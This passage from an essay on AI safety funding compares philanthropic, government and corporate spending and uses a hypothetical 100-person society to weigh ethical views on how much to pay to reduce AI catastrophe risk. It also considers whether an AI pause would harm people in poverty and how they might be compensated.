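Governments spend much less on the institutes that test AI systems. DSIT, the British science and technology department, plans to give the country's AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget of CAISI, the American equivalent, at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million. Together the two budgets come to less than a tenth of the philanthropic total, although other public bodies also pay for some safety research.

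The evidence on companies is indirect. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly counted staff and concluded that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the companies' research by title, but its results are hard to compare across companies because some list academic papers and others list blog posts. Neither method measures how much money or computing power the companies devote to safety.

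Companies spend far more on making AI more powerful than philanthropists spend on making it safe. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Some of that spending has nothing to do with AI. For every $400 of the total, philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety.

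Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, compared Jones's estimates with an estimate of just over $100 million for global safety spending in 2024, and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The $100 million estimate was too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that. The gap has also narrowed since then, and one per cent of American GDP, about $310 billion, is now around 170 times what philanthropists expect to spend this year.

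That is still an enormous gap, but money may not be able to close it quickly. Coefficient Giving reports that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Higher salaries would attract some of the people needed, and expensive computing could absorb a lot of money, but the field is still unlikely to be able to usefully spend 170 times as much next year.

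### One hundred people

The competing views are easier to compare in a hypothetical society of 100 people. Ninety have an income of $60,000 a year and ten have $20,000, which is the sufficiency threshold. Taking all income above the threshold would raise $3.6 million a year, or 64% of the society's total income of $5.6 million.

The average income is $56,000, the same as in Jones's calculations, so his figure of $10 million per life fits this society fairly well. At that figure, the lives of all 100 members are worth $1 billion, so lowering the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point is worth $10 million. The table shows three levies, each paid for ten years by only the richer 90 members. The 15.8% levy is the best policy in Jones's baseline case.

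| Levy (share of total income) | Each richer person pays per year | Income they keep | Total over ten years | Cut in risk worth that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $622 | $59,378 | $0.56 million | 0.06 points |
| 15.8% | $9,831 | $50,169 | $8.8 million | 0.9 points |
| 64% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $36 million | 3.6 points |

The last figure is too low because it leaves out diminishing marginal utility. If γ is 1, the cut in risk would have to be about six percentage points.

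The limit on sacrifice does not affect the choice between the first two levies, because even the 15.8% levy leaves the richer 90 members with two and a half times the threshold for having enough. Sufficiency does determine who may be asked to pay. If everyone paid the same share of their income, the ten poorer members would each lose $200 a year under the 1% levy and $3,160 under the 15.8% levy, and either loss would put them below the threshold.

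### What each view requires

How much this society should pay also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at the end of the ten years is 5%. The 1% levy would pay for a small programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the 15.8% levy for a large programme that lowers it by 0.5 points, and the 64% levy for a maximum programme that lowers it by one point. These effects are invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which each extra dollar achieves less.

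If the society survives, a million more people will live in it. That is 10,000 for each living member, about the ratio in the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill consider. The catastrophe could take two forms. In the first, AI kills all 100 members, and the million never exist. In the second, AI leaves the living unharmed, but the million spend their lives in deprivation.

| View | AI kills everyone | AI leaves later people deprived |
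|---|---|---|
| Lexical sufficiency, every risk counts | Maximum programme, if early death counts as lacking enough | Maximum programme |
| Weighted sufficiency, preventing a death or a deprived life counts five times | Large programme | Maximum programme, possibly more |
| Conditional sufficiency: whoever exists must be extremely likely to have enough | Anything from no programme to the maximum, depending on the standard | The same |
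| Limited aggregation | Small programme | Anything from no programme to the maximum, depending on how claims are discounted |
| Cost-benefit analysis for the living | Small programme | Only what the living would freely give |
| Strong longtermism | Maximum programme, unless the money does more good elsewhere or a cap on sacrifice applies | The same |

Cost-benefit analysis favours the small programme, which costs $560,000 and is worth $1 million to people alive today. Moving to the large programme would cost another $8.3 million and add only $4 million in benefits.

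If preventing a death counts five times as much, that $4 million counts as $20 million, and the large programme is worth its cost. The maximum programme is not, because it would cost another $27 million for a benefit that counts as $25 million. With a weight of six, it would be worth its cost if every dollar taken from the rich counted equally.

The conditional rule depends just as much on what "extremely likely" means. If it means 95%, the society has already done enough and owes nothing. If it means 95.5%, the society needs the large programme. At 99%, even the maximum programme falls short. The richer members must give up everything above the threshold, and a 4% risk still remains.

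Under limited aggregation, nobody can complain about the small programme when the danger is death. Each of the 90 richer members pays $6,220 over ten years for a reduction in risk worth $10,000 to them. The large programme would cost each of them a further $92,000 for a benefit of only $40,000. The ten poorer members would gain $40,000 each without paying, but their gains total far less than the richer members' net losses.

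It is harder to say what this view implies about the danger of deprivation. Suppose a lifetime of deprivation is about as bad as an early death. The small programme then gives each of the million later people a benefit worth $10,000, which is more than it costs any living person, and even the benefits of the larger programmes may be big enough to count. Added together, these benefits would justify paying the maximum. But if each claim is also discounted for the tiny chance that this particular person will ever exist, as in Rethink Priorities' argument, the claims shrink to almost nothing and the society need not pay anything. That discount is much harder to defend for claims to avoid deprivation than for claims to be born.

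Strong longtermists count the million people in both cases. When the danger is extinction, the small programme saves about 1,000 future lives in expectation, at $560 each. Moving up to the large programme saves 4,000 more at about $2,100 each, and moving from there to the maximum saves another 5,000 at about $5,400 each. Bed nets save a life for $4,000, so if the society could buy them for people elsewhere, a longtermist who expected no more than a million future people should stop at the large programme. If the future held ten times as many people, the last step would cost only $540 per life, and the longtermist would want the maximum.

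So the two views that demand the most, lexical sufficiency and strong longtermism, are the ones that people usually contrast.

### Changing the society

The limit starts to matter when the threshold is higher. At $50,000, the richer 90 have only $900,000 a year to spare, or 16% of total income. The 15.8% levy would take almost all of it and leave each of them $169 above the threshold. But the ten poorer members would each fall $30,000 short, and lifting them to the threshold would cost $300,000 a year. If that came first, only $600,000 would remain for safety, less than 11% of total income. A higher threshold therefore reduces what the rich can be required to spend on safety and increases what they owe the poor.

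The limit is tighter still when many people lack enough. Suppose the threshold is still $20,000, but 80 people have $10,000 and only 20 have $60,000. The rich have $800,000 above the threshold, which is exactly what it would cost to lift everyone else to it. A 1% levy for AI safety would take $20,000 of this and leave two people at $10,000. A sufficientarian could still approve of the levy if it prevented more deprivation than it left in place, but the society could no longer pay for it out of luxuries alone.

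The views differ most when spending does little to reduce risk. If every programme were a tenth as effective, the small one would cost $560,000 but be worth only $100,000 to people alive today, so it would fail a cost-benefit test. It would also fail, narrowly, under weighted sufficiency. A longtermist who expected a million future people would be paying $5,600 per life and should fund bed nets instead. Lexical sufficiency would still require the maximum programme, because that programme would lower the risk of deprivation by some amount.

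### When does delay hurt people who lack enough?

In this society, reducing AI risk costs only money, which the rich can pay. But slowing AI development can make people worse off even if they would never have paid a safety tax.

Many people have little to lose. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, on less than $3.00 a day after adjusting for prices in each country. It expects the share to fall only to 9.8% by 2026. A threshold based on needs gives a higher number. Global Issues' *Rise in poverty is ‘a wake-up call for the world’* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people live in "multidimensional" poverty, which covers several overlapping hardships, and that the number has risen for the first time in 15 years. At $8.30 a day, a line better suited to upper-middle-income countries, the World Bank's *Poverty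 and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025) counts 3.7 billion poor people.

Growth alone may not lift people out of extreme poverty. Daniel Gerszon Mahler, an economist at the World Bank, reports projections that 600 million more people could fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths. If AI could change that, delaying it would be a serious matter.

However, most of what AI does for poor people now does not depend on the most advanced systems. The examples in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) are mainly "small AI", its term for cheap tools that people can use by text message or on a basic phone. AI weather forecasts are one of the best examples. Companies and research institutes have already made global AI weather models freely available, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), and farmers in several randomised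 trials changed their decisions in response to accurate forecasts. A pause in training more powerful models would not take these forecasts away.

Poor people also face obstacles that better models would not remove. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). Reliable electricity would help pupils in those schools more than the next generation of AI would.

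The effects of a slowdown therefore depend heavily on its design. A limit on the largest training runs would hardly affect a clinic that uses a small model to read X-rays. A tax on all AI chips could make the clinic's tools more expensive, and a ban on publishing models could stop local developers from adapting them to their own languages.

Poor people may lose more from delay in the long run. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

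These forecasts allow a rough estimate of how many lives a one-year pause would lose. If the whole difference is due to AI, and the pause delays all the gains by a year, then each year until 2050 the world would get the gains it would otherwise have had the year before. Over the whole period, it would lose one year of gains at the 2050 level, or about 1.15 million lives.

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of today's population would kill about 820 million people. If only these deaths count, a one-year pause is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of such a catastrophe by more than 0.14 percentage points. This threshold is small compared with the four-point difference between the experts' slow and rapid scenarios for 2050, although nobody knows how much of that difference a one-year pause would remove.

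The pause may have to reduce risk by more if priority goes to the very poor. If everyone who died of these diseases because of the pause was in extreme poverty, and a catastrophe that struck at random would kill about 82 million extremely poor people, then for them alone the pause would have to lower the risk by 1.4 points, ten times as much. A sufficientarian who sets a low threshold and considers only people already below it should be much more reluctant to support a pause than someone who counts every life equally. If an early death is itself a way of lacking enough, the richer victims count too, and the required reduction is again 0.14 points.

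Both figures are crude. They leave out every other disease and any effect on income. However, many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be decisive in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and money is short.

Income forecasts give less support to the claim that a slowdown hurts the poor. The same experts expect rapid AI progress to raise growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades. In developing countries, they expect growth of close to 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. They also expect life satisfaction to stay almost flat, which matters to anyone who defines "enough" as contentment.

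The World Bank is more hopeful and thinks AI could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation and could make 16.2% meaningfully more productive. In rich countries the figures are 14.2% and 18.7%. But most of the Bank's examples involve spreading and adapting existing tools, which governments could do during a pause.

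### Could compensation answer the objection?

If a slowdown harms poor people, the countries that impose it could offset the harm. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post estimates that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000. Saving 1.15 million people for each year of delay would then cost $5.75 billion, less than 1% of what the four large technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The cost per life would rise as the charities used up their best opportunities. This spending would also far exceed the roughly $1 billion that GiveWell expects to direct this year, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

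A larger programme could aim at poverty itself. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, people in extreme poverty consume an average of $1.95 a day, while the world average is $22. They therefore fall short of the $3.00 line by an average of $1.05 a day, or $383 a year. Closing that gap for 824 million people would cost about $316 billion a year, roughly half of one per cent of world consumption and close to 1% of American GDP. The true cost might be lower, because a dollar buys more in poor countries, or higher, because no government could identify everyone below the line and give each person exactly the amount they lack.

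By contrast, the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety this year would give each of these people about $2.25, so current safety spending is not what keeps them poor. But spending 1% of American GDP on safety would use money that could in principle bring everyone up to the line.

Compensation has a more basic problem when the loss is a life. A bed net that saves one child does nothing for another who dies because a vaccine came late. This makes no difference under the shortfall rule, where only the total matters, but it matters a good deal if each person has a separate claim. The best reply is that nobody knows yet which children a delay would harm. If a government pays for bed nets and clinics in the places most at risk, every child there can have a better chance of survival than if there had been neither delay nor compensation. That reply works only if the help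 reaches the places where the losses would occur, and does so before they occur.

The payment must also be on top of the money that a sufficientarian thinks rich countries already owe people in extreme poverty, which is enough to live on. If a country pays part of what it already owes and calls it compensation for slower AI, it has not compensated the poor for what they lost through the delay.

Some of the money is already moving in this direction. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, also made the $1 billion commitment to GiveWell. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving by default donates its shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. These gifts are voluntary and come from one funder, which could stop giving at any time. A government that slowed AI by law would need a more dependable source, such as a fixed share of the revenue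 from a tax on the largest training runs.
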